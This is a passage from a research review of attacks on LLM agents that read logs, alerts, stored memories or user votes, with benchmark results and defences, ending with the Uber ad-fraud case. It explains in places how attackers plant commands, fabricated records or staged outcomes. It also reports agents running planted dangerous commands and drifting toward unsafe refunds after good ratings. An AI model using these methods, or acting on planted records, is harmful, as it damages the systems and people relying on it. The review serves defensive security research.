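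With AIOpsShield in place, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. To test whether the defence impaired normal work, the researchers gave the Flash agent 12 genuine fault-handling tasks, three times each, with no attacker. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. The test was small, and the agent failed half the runs even without the defence. Removing user text could also matter more for faults that depend on exactly what a user typed.

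The security result is also limited in scope. AIOpsShield searches for writable fields with the same crawler and request generator that the attack uses, so the test was unlikely to reveal a field that both had missed. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete search or records with no regular structure would leave gaps. The defence also doesn't protect against an attacker who plants a malicious tool or poisons another source that the agent reads.

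Other researchers have proposed keeping the text but marking its source. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends separating the fields that a cloud provider generates from those that clients supply, and limiting the length of the client-supplied fields before a model reads them, but its prototype doesn't do this yet. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, attach a source label to each piece of data when a tool returns it, so that later checks don't have to trust claims in the text about its origin.

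### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and newer ones differ widely in how they handle planted text. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs and error reports. Thirty-two records contained a harmful command, usually presented as the documented fix for an error, and ten contained only harmless material. The agents could issue commands, which the test software intercepted. Shah ran each record five times per model.

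| Model | Ran the planted command | Issued any dangerous command, attack records | Issued any dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
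| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in almost a fifth of the attack trials it issued a different command that Shah classed as dangerous. It issued no such commands in the harmless trials, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands at about the same rate in both kinds of trial, so they may have had little to do with the attack. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and calls this method brittle.

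Telling the agents to report their findings without applying fixes reduced the rate at which they ran planted commands to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran them in 30% of trials. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attack records and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. Devstral 2 justified a planted command by saying, "The resolution is documented in the logs."

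Security teams use similar agents to sort alerts, and much of what those agents read comes from an intruder's own requests. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added text to 120 records of simulated attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify them. The model never labelled an attack benign when the text told it to ignore earlier instructions, but it did in 68% of cases when the text posed as notes from a security administrator. When asked to write summaries instead, the model omitted or played down the attack in 96% of cases where the text imitated the end of the log and a benign verdict.

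Pandey and Bhujang's defences reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would work 92% of the time. In tests on the real model, GPT-4o-mini, direct orders never worked, which suggests that old results may not apply to new models. GPT-4o-mini is itself an old model, and Pandey and Bhujang tested no others.

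Small open models can be very easy to mislead. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) put a customer's note into the error message of a failed software test, and one of three open models acted on it in 156 of 165 trials. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested network-operations agents built on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 trials.

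Shayoni and colleagues eliminated these unsafe actions with a check outside the model. Before a major change, the software looked for a matching approval in a separate record that the attacker couldn't alter. The check still allowed all the legitimate changes. It shows that someone has authorised a change, but not that the change will help. If the person approving it relies on the agent's false diagnosis, the check may still allow a harmful change.

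The security company Tenet demonstrated a technique called GhostJacking against agents connected to the commercial web services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, SC Media reported in August 2026. In the Cloudflare case, a firewall blocks and logs a malicious request, and an agent that later reviews the log treats the text in it as instructions. One frontier coding agent followed the planted text in nine of ten attempts, according to Churchill's blog post *The firewall blocked the attack* (2026). PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

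Tenet's researchers tested an earlier technique on working systems. They submitted fake error reports, and AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. The count is evidence that such an attack can work in practice, but it doesn't measure how often one would succeed.

### Planted instructions and planted evidence

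Most of these attacks mix a false account of the facts with a recommended action, so their success rates don't show which part persuaded the agent. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) separated the two using 90 cases in which an agent handled office work, maintained a software project or settled disputes between buyers and sellers. In each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and varied only the false claim that led to it. The table illustrates the claims with a buyer who wants a larger refund than the order record allows. Its success rates are averages over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

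| What the planted text was about | Example | Success without a defence | Success with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Pay the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
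| The meaning of an observation | The displayed amount leaves out repair costs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The larger amount is the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter uses a language model to find and remove planted text. It stopped most of the orders but was much less effective against false statements of fact. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed about 80% of the texts that stated a goal and only about 30% of those that misdescribed an observation or the current state. When a false statement got through, the agents followed it about as often as they had without the filter.

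*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found a similar difference. Against advanced defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials. Planted text that agents mistook for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author, succeeded in up to 50%.

False claims about consequences are the closest of the six types to a false impact estimate, since they concern what an action will do. They were among the least successful, and the filter stopped most of them. But each was an explicit prediction written as a sentence, which a filter can recognise. The result therefore provides little evidence about an agent that draws the same false conclusion from a series of recorded outcomes.

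The agents also had an advantage that a log may not provide, because the user's request in each case either settled the disputed decision or named a trusted record or procedure that did. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted an attack, they cited that authority about 99% of the time. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues deliberately exclude false claims made by a source with the authority to make them. They class these as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. A client program's misreports of its own errors fall into this category, as do many planted correlations.

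### Patterns in the numbers

Some automated defenders act on signals without reading written explanations. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies of agents that use reinforcement learning to defend computer networks. Molina-Markham and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker could poison such a system by tampering with its telemetry. Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) examined an attacker who manipulates the agent's signals to influence its actions. Both studies assumed an attacker with privileged access inside the network, which an outsider sending web requests doesn't have.

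There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker plants a purely numerical correlation in the logs an LLM agent reads. In such a test, the agent would see no written diagnosis or advice and would have to infer from counts, times and outcomes that a harmful action works. The 90% success rate for written explanations doesn't show how often this attack would succeed. An agent might overlook a numerical pattern that it would have believed if it were stated in writing, but it would also have no suspicious text to notice.

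The most similar tests do not include an attacker. In *TraceBench* (2026), four LLM agents received measurements from simulated mechanical systems and had to decide whether someone had altered a property of the system and, if so, which one. The agents did much better when they had information about the system, and they relied mainly on printed numbers and seldom used graphs. The test shows that researchers can measure how well agents infer causes from numbers under controlled conditions, and researchers could add false measurements to the same design.

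*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that one agent working on realistic telemetry often failed to examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. An attacker might therefore distract such an agent from the real anomaly by creating a conspicuous one.

Missing records can also mislead an agent. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five approaches on 1,247 security alerts, and each missed at least 40.4% of the alerts caused by attacks. The agents were more likely to dismiss these alerts when their searches returned no records, so an intruder who can delete or suppress records might avoid detection.

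The experiment by Pasquini and colleagues also suggests how an outsider could plant a numerical pattern. Their attacker caused the errors, and so could have ended them at any time. An attacker could keep sending bad requests while the agent restarts the server, then stop once the agent installs the vulnerable version, since outsiders can often find out which version a server is running. The telemetry would then accurately show that the errors ended after the downgrade.

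If the agent compares how often past remedies worked, a few such incidents could change which one it prefers. For example, if restarting has cleared 70 of 100 alerts and downgrading has worked in one of two attempts, two staged incidents would raise downgrading to three successes out of four, ahead of restarting. Like the attacker Jun and colleagues studied, this attacker sees the agent's action before deciding the outcome, but can do so only in incidents the attacker causes. AIOpsShield wouldn't remove the pattern, because the error counts are true and contain no text from outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test this, since each of their trials ended when the agent proposed a remedy.

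Even without an attacker, an alert that stops is weak evidence that a repair worked. *SREGym* (2026), which tests operations agents on live systems, reports that a simple program could "solve" 8 of 18 repair tasks in an earlier benchmark by restarting parts of the system until the alert cleared, although the underlying defects remained.

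## Experiments on agents that learn from stored experience and user votes

A wrong conclusion about a repair does more damage if the agent records it, because the agent may rely on it in later incidents without rechecking the evidence. Agents with an experience memory routinely record and reuse their conclusions in a four-step loop.

1. The agent acts, for example by running a tool or paying a refund.
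2. It records an outcome, such as an error message, a customer's rating or its own judgement of whether the task succeeded.
3. A language model reads the record of the run and writes a lesson from it.
4. In a later task, the agent retrieves the lesson and reads it before acting.

The lesson is an impact estimate written in words, usually without a sample size or margin of error. An attacker can falsify the outcome in step 2, supply whole runs for step 3, or influence which runs the model reads when it writes the lesson.

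### Lessons from chance failures

Lessons can mislead an agent even without tampering. *Lessons from Luck* (October 2026) tested this with 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that differed only in reliability. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the more reliable tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

In the main condition, a scripted agent used the better tool, which failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions released with ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result of the last run and one note, and chose a tool for the next run. The choice was easy because the better tool would still have been well ahead in the log after one more failure.

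Averaged over 11 models, agents chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when the note was the lesson written from the failure, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant. All the agents already knew about the failure, so the lesson added no information about the tools. The lesson did harm only when the agents also knew that the last run had failed. When the last run had succeeded, agents given the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The paper prints three of the lessons that misled agents. Each advised switching tools if an error occurred during a run, and the agent that read it applied this advice to its first choice in the next run.

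Some of these choices were defensible, because in half the tasks a recent failure might have been a sign of a continuing fault. The lesson's effect in those tasks was 18.1 percentage points. It was only 4.2 points in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events.

A lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. The agents chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank uses a different instruction after a failure. The writer has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a mistake even when the run failed by chance. The study had no attacker, but its result suggests that an outsider who can make a good tool fail once, at the right moment, could get the agent to write the misleading lesson itself.

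The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they had the lesson or the irrelevant note. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated effects were about 5 and 3 points, too small to pass the study's stricter test. The table gives the rates for the other six models and the results of two changes to the lesson-writing instruction. One change added that the writer should judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change.

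| Chose the worse tool after a chance failure | Original instruction | Added note on judging decisions | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
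| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Both may also have a drawback, since a writer allowed to leave everything unchanged might be slow to notice when a tool has really broken. The study couldn't measure this because none of its failures came from a broken tool.

The study also tested a planted order to use the worse tool, with no reason given. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, yet lessons from chance failures misled both models. Both would have looked safe in a security test that used only planted orders.

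### Learning what earns good ratings

Many agents learn from a substitute for their actual goal, such as customer ratings. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined how this can go wrong without an attacker. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request.

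Without the memory, none of the seven models did anything the judges considered unsafe. With it, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past feedback in more than 60% of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent's memory suggested that reassurance was well received, and it advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

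Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent on ten fixed requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This was a single small simulation, so the timing of the change matters less than the fact that one rewarded mistake caused it.

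Customers do like refunds, so the association is real, but the agent wrongly treats a rating as the outcome the shop cares about. To exploit this, fraudsters would only have to lie about their claim and give five stars whenever the agent pays. Shao and colleagues told the agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently, which reduced the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

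### Five points where an attacker can intervene

The benchmark in *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of deliberate attacks on lesson-writing. In each case, a model reads a few records of past runs and condenses them into a rule of at most 120 words. The same model then uses the rule to make a decision, without seeing the records again. The researchers compare the rule it forms under clean conditions with the one it forms after an attacker interferes at one of five points.

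- Content: the attacker writes the finished rule directly into memory.
- Evidence: the attacker replaces some genuine records with fabricated ones.
- Scope: every record is genuine, but the attacker arranges for the agent to see a habit succeed mainly in situations that suit it, so that the agent extends it to others.
- Selection: the attacker influences which genuine records the memory keeps.
- Path: the agent reads the same genuine records in a different order.

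An evidence attack is the simplest form of planted correlation. In one case, the agent has to decide when to merge customer-support tickets. A genuine record describes a successful merge of two tickets with matching account and order numbers. In a fabricated record, merging tickets that don't match also solves the customer's problem.

A question is eligible only if the model answers it correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory, and if the attacker wants a different answer. The attack success rate is the share of eligible questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer after the attack. The eligibility rule keeps mistakes the model would have made anyway from counting as successful attacks. It also limits the test to questions the model could already answer without memory. The results therefore don't cover an agent that can tell which action works only from its records,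 and such an agent could well be easier to mislead.

| Attack success, multiple-choice questions | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 44.7% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0% | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
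| GLM-5.2 | 64.1% | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |

When the models answered in their own words, the average across the five attacks was higher for every model, ranging from 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 87.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But fewer of those questions were eligible, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Fabricated records succeeded in 19.1% to 78.5% of eligible questions. On average, three of the four records were false, so an agent with no other information would have been right to follow them. But these models had answered correctly without any memory, and they often abandoned the right answer after reading three short reports.

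Each case had a pool of about nine records, all genuine, and the memory kept four of them. Selection attacks still succeeded on 52.4% to 84.3% of eligible questions. Checking that each record is true is therefore not enough to stop these attacks, for the same reason that deleting true complaints could reverse the refund comparison.

Pan and colleagues point out that an outsider can choose which records an agent keeps just by controlling when jobs finish. If a memory keeps only the most recent successes, anyone who can delay some jobs and hurry others can determine which successes remain. In the researchers' simulation, an attacker who controlled only when events finished reproduced the intended memory in all 144 selection cases and all 209 path cases. The simulation gave the attacker full control of the timing and assumed that all the successful events already existed, so the result shows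 that such an attack is possible but not how hard it would be.

### Defences tested on these memories

Pan and colleagues tested five defences on DeepSeek V4 Flash. A keyword filter looks for phrases typical of injected commands. Memory sanitisation removes suspicious sentences before storage, and an LLM judge decides whether to admit each record. Task Shield checks whether the memory's instructions and the agent's answer serve the user's task. A-MemGuard works out what each record would imply for the current question and quarantines records whose implications differ from the consensus.

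| Attack success with each defence | Evidence | Selection | Path | Average of all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Keyword filter | 66.2% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Memory sanitisation | 66.2% | 68.9% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| LLM judge | 65.3% | 68.2% | 53.6% | 57.5% |
| Task Shield | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 63.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

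The keyword filter removed nothing because the attacks contained no suspicious phrases. A-MemGuard did best overall, but nearly all of its benefit was against path attacks. Against fabricated evidence, it intervened on 26.8% of records in the clean histories and only 16.2% in the poisoned ones. Fabricated records agree with one another, while the varied experiences in a clean history can conflict. When fabricated records are also the majority, they determine the consensus and make genuine records the outliers.

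On Claude Sonnet 5, the best defence lowered the average attack success rate only from 35.2% to 32.3%. A-MemGuard raised the success rate of evidence attacks on that model from 19.1% to 30.7%.

These tests have two important limits. All the defences that use a language model ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and none of them had any information about where a record came from. Checking sources might catch fabricated records, but it would pass every record in a selection or path attack. Other researchers audit memories by tracing a bad decision back to the entries behind it, but Pan and colleagues didn't test that approach.

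Changing how the agent forms its memory helped much more than filtering. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its rule from the full pool of records rather than the attacker's selection, it kept to the right answer on 96.2% of eligible questions instead of 28.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 47.6% to 93.7%. Part of this gain probably came from having more records to read.

Order mattered in path attacks because the agent updated its rule after each record, and the last record had the most influence. On the questions eligible under every updating method tested, reading all the records together cut attack success from 53.7% to zero for DeepSeek and from 33.5% to 1.7% for Claude. Giving recent records more weight raised the rates to 99.3% for DeepSeek and 58.0% for Claude. Designers often favour recent data for good reason, since tools and customers change, but they would have to weigh that benefit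 against the higher risk of a successful attack.

### False successes in a searchable memory

An agent with thousands of past runs can't read them all before every decision, so it searches for those that resemble the current task. An attacker can write records that the search is likely to find. Pan and colleagues tested a memory that stores each run separately and retrieves the two most relevant to each question. Fabricated records accounted for 83.5% of those retrieved, and the attack succeeded on 50.2% of 219 eligible questions.

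In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied the search step. They targeted a data-analysis agent, built on GPT-4o, that reads project documents and can run code it finds in them. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary guidance but causes the agent to save records of supposed past successes to its memory. In the test, 100 of these records described sound practice. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, but were labeled as safe and validated.

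The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false successes. Such records made up only 9.1% of the store, so picking 48 at random would have returned about four. The agent used results from two searches, one by shared words and one by similar meaning, so a planted record needed to match a request in only one of these ways.

The relevant contamination rate is the share of contaminated records among those the agent uses for a decision, as with a rarely tried arm in a log.

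The 47.9% figure measures what the agent retrieved. Srivastava and He don't report how often the agent then took the shortcut. They wrote the planted records and the test requests themselves, and the same document supplied all 110 records. Ten false records might face more competition for retrieval in a large existing memory. Another group, whose own attack appears below, later ran MemoryGraft against a GPT-4o agent solving school-level maths problems. MemoryGraft spoiled 52.6% of the answers, but only 5.4% when a second language model screened the inputs and memories.

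Srivastava and He proposed, but did not test, adding a cryptographic signature to every record. The agent would sign the record of a run only after completing the run successfully, and would ignore unsigned records when searching its memory. This should exclude records of successes that never happened, but it wouldn't exclude the record of a real run that an attacker had set up.

### Correct methods and invented disasters

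In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) try to get an agent to write a bad rule from cases that look reasonable. The attacker has only a normal user's access and describes situations in which an unusual method happens to be right. The attacker hopes the agent will turn this method into a general rule and use it where it is wrong.

The attack used ten cases each for maths problems, medical exam questions and tasks that require software tools. Only two of the ten showed the unusual method succeeding, while the other eight showed an ordinary method failing. The cases also described severe consequences. In one set, a travel agent books trips without checking the weather, and the travellers run into a hurricane or a blizzard. The agent under attack wrote a rule to check the forecast before making any booking. When a user later asked for a flight to an indoor business meeting, it checked the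 weather first. The unnecessary check did no harm beyond wasting time and money, which was the attacker's aim in that domain.

Wang and colleagues call these cases clean because the recommended method is correct in its own setting, although the disasters that the attack depends on are invented. The table shows how often the attack made a GPT-4o agent answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right or, for tool use, take unnecessary steps.

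| Attack success on GPT-4o | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |
| Cases without the invented consequences | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Agent keeps the cases but writes no lesson | 47.1% | 34.3% | 64.9% |
| Agent looks for other cases before writing the lesson | 37.4% | 27.4% | 46.5% |
| Several agents debate the lesson first | 28.9% | 21.4% | 30.7% |

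The evidence that true but unrepresentative experience alone can mislead an agent is therefore much weaker here than the headline figures suggest. An agent given only the problems and their correct but untypical solutions went wrong in 10% to 18% of later tasks. MemForm's scope attacks, which also used genuine records and no invented disasters, succeeded more often, but they were tested on different models and success was measured differently.

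The invented consequences made the attack hard to filter. An LLM auditor reduced its success rate in maths only from 59.1% to 40.3%, but reduced the rates of four other attacks, including MemoryGraft, to below 15%. In the tool-use domain, the attack still worked on 72% of tasks after 50 further ordinary queries.

Wang and colleagues mixed the planted cases with ordinary ones in varying proportions. The attack worked best when the agent reflected only on planted cases, and it had little effect when they made up a small share. A shop's agent would therefore be harder to mislead this way if it drew its lessons from hundreds of customers at a time than if it wrote a lesson after each conversation.

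### Does capability make an agent more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable agents can be easier to mislead. Their attack worked about twice as often on GPT-4o as on the smaller GPT-4o mini, where its success rates were 30.6% in maths, 29.7% in medicine and 30.7% in tool use. Pasquini and colleagues found the opposite in agents that read system logs. GPT-4.1 adopted the planted remedy somewhat less often than the older GPT-4o.

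The findings can both be true, because the two attacks require different things of the model. A planted log entry works if the agent simply accepts a conclusion that someone else has written, whereas OEP requires the agent to find a pattern in ten cases, express it as a rule and apply the rule consistently to new problems. A weak model may fail at any of these steps. In maths, GPT-4o wrote the harmful rule 77.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 55.7%. A better model may be less likely to accept a planted conclusion but better at learning from planted experience.

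The scoring could also explain part of the gap. In maths and medicine, the attack counts as successful only if it spoils an answer that would have been right, and a weaker model has fewer right answers to spoil.

Neither comparison supports a general rule about capability. The three other models that Wang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 Max, had rates similar to GPT-4o's or slightly lower, so the evidence for the claimed trend comes largely from one small model. They also tested GPT-5.4 in a different agent framework, OpenClaw, where the attack lowered accuracy by 70 points in maths and 24 in medicine. The drops for GPT-4o in a LangChain agent were 54 and 41 points. Since both the model and the framework changed, the test can't show which one caused the differences.

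Newer models don't show a clear pattern either. In *Lessons from Luck*, Qwen 3.8 Max was the most easily misled model, while the leading Claude and GPT models were unaffected. Shao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to repeat whatever had earned good feedback and GPT-5 the least likely, although both were among the strongest models they tested. How developers train a model to treat its memory may matter more than its general ability, but none of these experiments separates the effects of the two.

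### Votes that retrain the model

A poisoned memory affects only the agents that read it. Many companies also retrain the underlying model on customers' upvotes and downvotes, which can change its behaviour for everyone. The votes serve as recorded outcomes, and training makes upvoted responses more likely. An attacker who can get a false statement upvoted plants a correlation between that statement and user approval in the training data.

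*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how users who can vote on a model's responses, but can't write them, could still teach it a falsehood. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the response if it gives the false statement and downvotes it if it gives the true one. The attacker can add an ordinary question on the same subject, so that the model learns to give the false answer when other users ask that question.

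The random choice matters because votes influence training most when the model produces an even mixture of the two responses. If the model never produced the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, an upvote would teach it very little. In causal estimation terms, the attacker has created overlap between two responses where there was none before. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-5, the model produced a balanced mixture of the two responses.

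They ran the training itself on much smaller models, mainly Zephyr-7B, with some checks on Qwen 2.5-7B, both of which have about seven billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The main training method, KTO, makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The researchers also tested DPO, which learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred.

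Hillel and colleagues first assumed an attacker with privileged access who could write training examples directly, to find the most that feedback could achieve. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit for ordinary users, who can only use prompts and votes. Hillel and colleagues report that a few hundred ordinary interactions were enough to make the model assert invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. The attack worked with both training methods.

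All of this assumes that the company trains on the attacker's conversations with little filtering. The company could discard conversations in which the user dictates the possible answers, or limit how many votes it uses from each account. Either step would remove much of the data this attack needs, unless the attacker found less obvious prompts or registered more accounts.

The result also depends on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the votes or a certain number. If the share matters, matching the experiment's 10% in a training set of a million votes would take 100,000 votes, far more than one ordinary user could cast. If the number matters, 200 might still be enough. Hillel and colleagues favour the second view, citing research in which poisoning's success depended on the number of malicious examples rather than their proportion. The experiment used a seven-billion-parameter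 model trained on 2,000 examples, which is too small a test to establish which view is right for a commercial system.

Routine quality checks may not reveal the change. The model scored 62.9% on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning after the privileged attack, compared with 63.2% before.

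## Field cases in reviews, recommendations and advertising

Researchers staged the attacks described so far, but people have also planted false records for money in advertising and online shopping. Evidence from these cases is messier than experimental evidence because nobody has a clean copy of the data for comparison, and because much of the evidence comes from lawsuits in which both sides had money at stake.

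### Last-click attribution

A company that pays to promote an app needs to know which adverts lead people to install it. Many companies use last-click attribution. When someone installs the app, the company (or a measurement firm it hires) searches recent clicks on its adverts for the latest one that seems to come from the same phone. The advertising network responsible for that click gets credit for the install and earns a fee. If there is no such click, the install counts as organic and no network earns a fee.

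This is a crude impact estimate because it treats every credited install as one that would not have happened without the advert. In potential-outcomes notation, the company observes Y(1) = 1 and assumes Y(0) = 0. Even honest networks benefit from this assumption, because some people who click on an advert for a well-known app were about to install it anyway.

A dishonest network can exploit the same assumption without showing any adverts, by reporting false clicks from a large number of phones. The industry calls this click flooding. Suppose 1,000 people a day install an app of their own accord, and the attribution rule credits clicks from the previous seven days. If the network reports one false click a week from each of 30% of all phones, about 300 of those people will have a recent click on record, and the network will collect about 300 fees a day. It doesn't have to predict who will install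 the app. Very few of the false clicks are followed by an install, but that hardly matters because the network is paid by the install.

A false click can also displace a genuine one. If someone clicks on a real advert on Monday and installs the app on Wednesday, a false click on Tuesday gives the dishonest network the credit. The honest network's results then look worse than they are, and it may lose part of its budget.

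The refund fraudsters added cases to the log. In click flooding, the installs can all be real, and only the record of what preceded them is false. The company could verify every outcome in its log and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the attacker has moved good outcomes from the group without adverts to the group with them.

### Uber's suspended campaign

In the best-known case, the ride-hailing company Uber paid the mobile advertising agency Fetch Media $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017, according to court documents cited by Parker in *Campaign India*. Fetch placed the adverts through networks such as Phunware, YouAppi and Taptica. A separate company, TUNE, tracked the clicks and credited the network responsible for the last click, according to a court filing that summarises Uber's complaint (YouAppi, 2020).

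Uber became suspicious after asking Fetch in early 2017 to keep Uber's adverts off networks associated with Breitbart News, a far-right website. Fetch claimed it had done so, but according to Parker the number of app downloads, which determined Fetch's pay, stayed largely the same. MediaPost's *Uber Files Lawsuit Against Fetch Media For Ad Fraud* adds that consumers complained about seeing the adverts on sites Uber had ruled out. Uber alleged in its lawsuit that clicks logged under the names of two game apps had actually come from Breitbart.

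Uber suspended its paid campaign in March 2017, which created an unplanned experiment. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* reports that Uber saw no substantial drop in total installs, and that organic installs rose by almost exactly as much as installs credited to mobile adverts fell. Suppose a company with 600 credited and 400 organic installs a day stops advertising and then gets 980 organic installs a day. Its adverts were adding about 20 installs a day, or 3% of the 600 it was paying for.

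If Uber's figures are right, this is good evidence that most of the credited installs would have happened anyway, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out a simultaneous change in demand. The same figures are much weaker evidence of fraud. Honest adverts shown mainly to people who were about to install the app would produce the same pattern, because last-click attribution would credit those installs too.

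The case for fraud depends on other details, which Uber set out in a June 2019 lawsuit against five networks. According to AdExchanger, the networks had received $70 million through Fetch. In YouAppi's reports, one flashlight app produced 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's adverts, although only 54,735 people a day used the app. Two other defendants, BidMotion and Hydrane, reported buying most of their adverts from exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it was unaware of any such purchases. Uber also alleged that the networks often left out the identifiers of individual phones. Without them, TUNE had to match clicks to installs by "fingerprinting", a probabilistic method that is easier to fool.

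YouAppi disputed its part in this, arguing in its filing that TUNE counted the clicks, Fetch compiled the reports and a third party supplied the number of daily users, so it could not have falsified any of them. It also pointed out that Uber had allowed fingerprinting because mobile websites can't track phone identifiers.

The court had already found an earlier version of Uber's complaint inadequate. In passages that YouAppi quotes, the court wrote that Uber had not explained how YouAppi would know the click counts were false, and that neither YouAppi nor the publishers were paid for clicks that did not lead to an install. The court was assessing Uber's pleading and made no finding about what had happened. Its remark about payment also leaves out that a false click earns a fee whenever an organic install happens to follow it, which is how click flooding makes money.

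### How the lawsuits ended

Uber first sued Fetch in federal court in September 2017. Stempel (2018) reports that Uber dropped the case that December, saying it would pursue related claims in a San Francisco state court, and that Fetch then sued Uber over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Fetch called the fraud claims baseless and said it had helped Uber acquire more than 37 million users. AdExchanger later wrote that Uber had voluntarily withdrawn its complaint. According to YouAppi's filing, Uber's claims against Fetch ended in a court-approved settlement. Uber disputed the settlement's effect on its other lawsuits but apparently did not dispute that the settlement existed.

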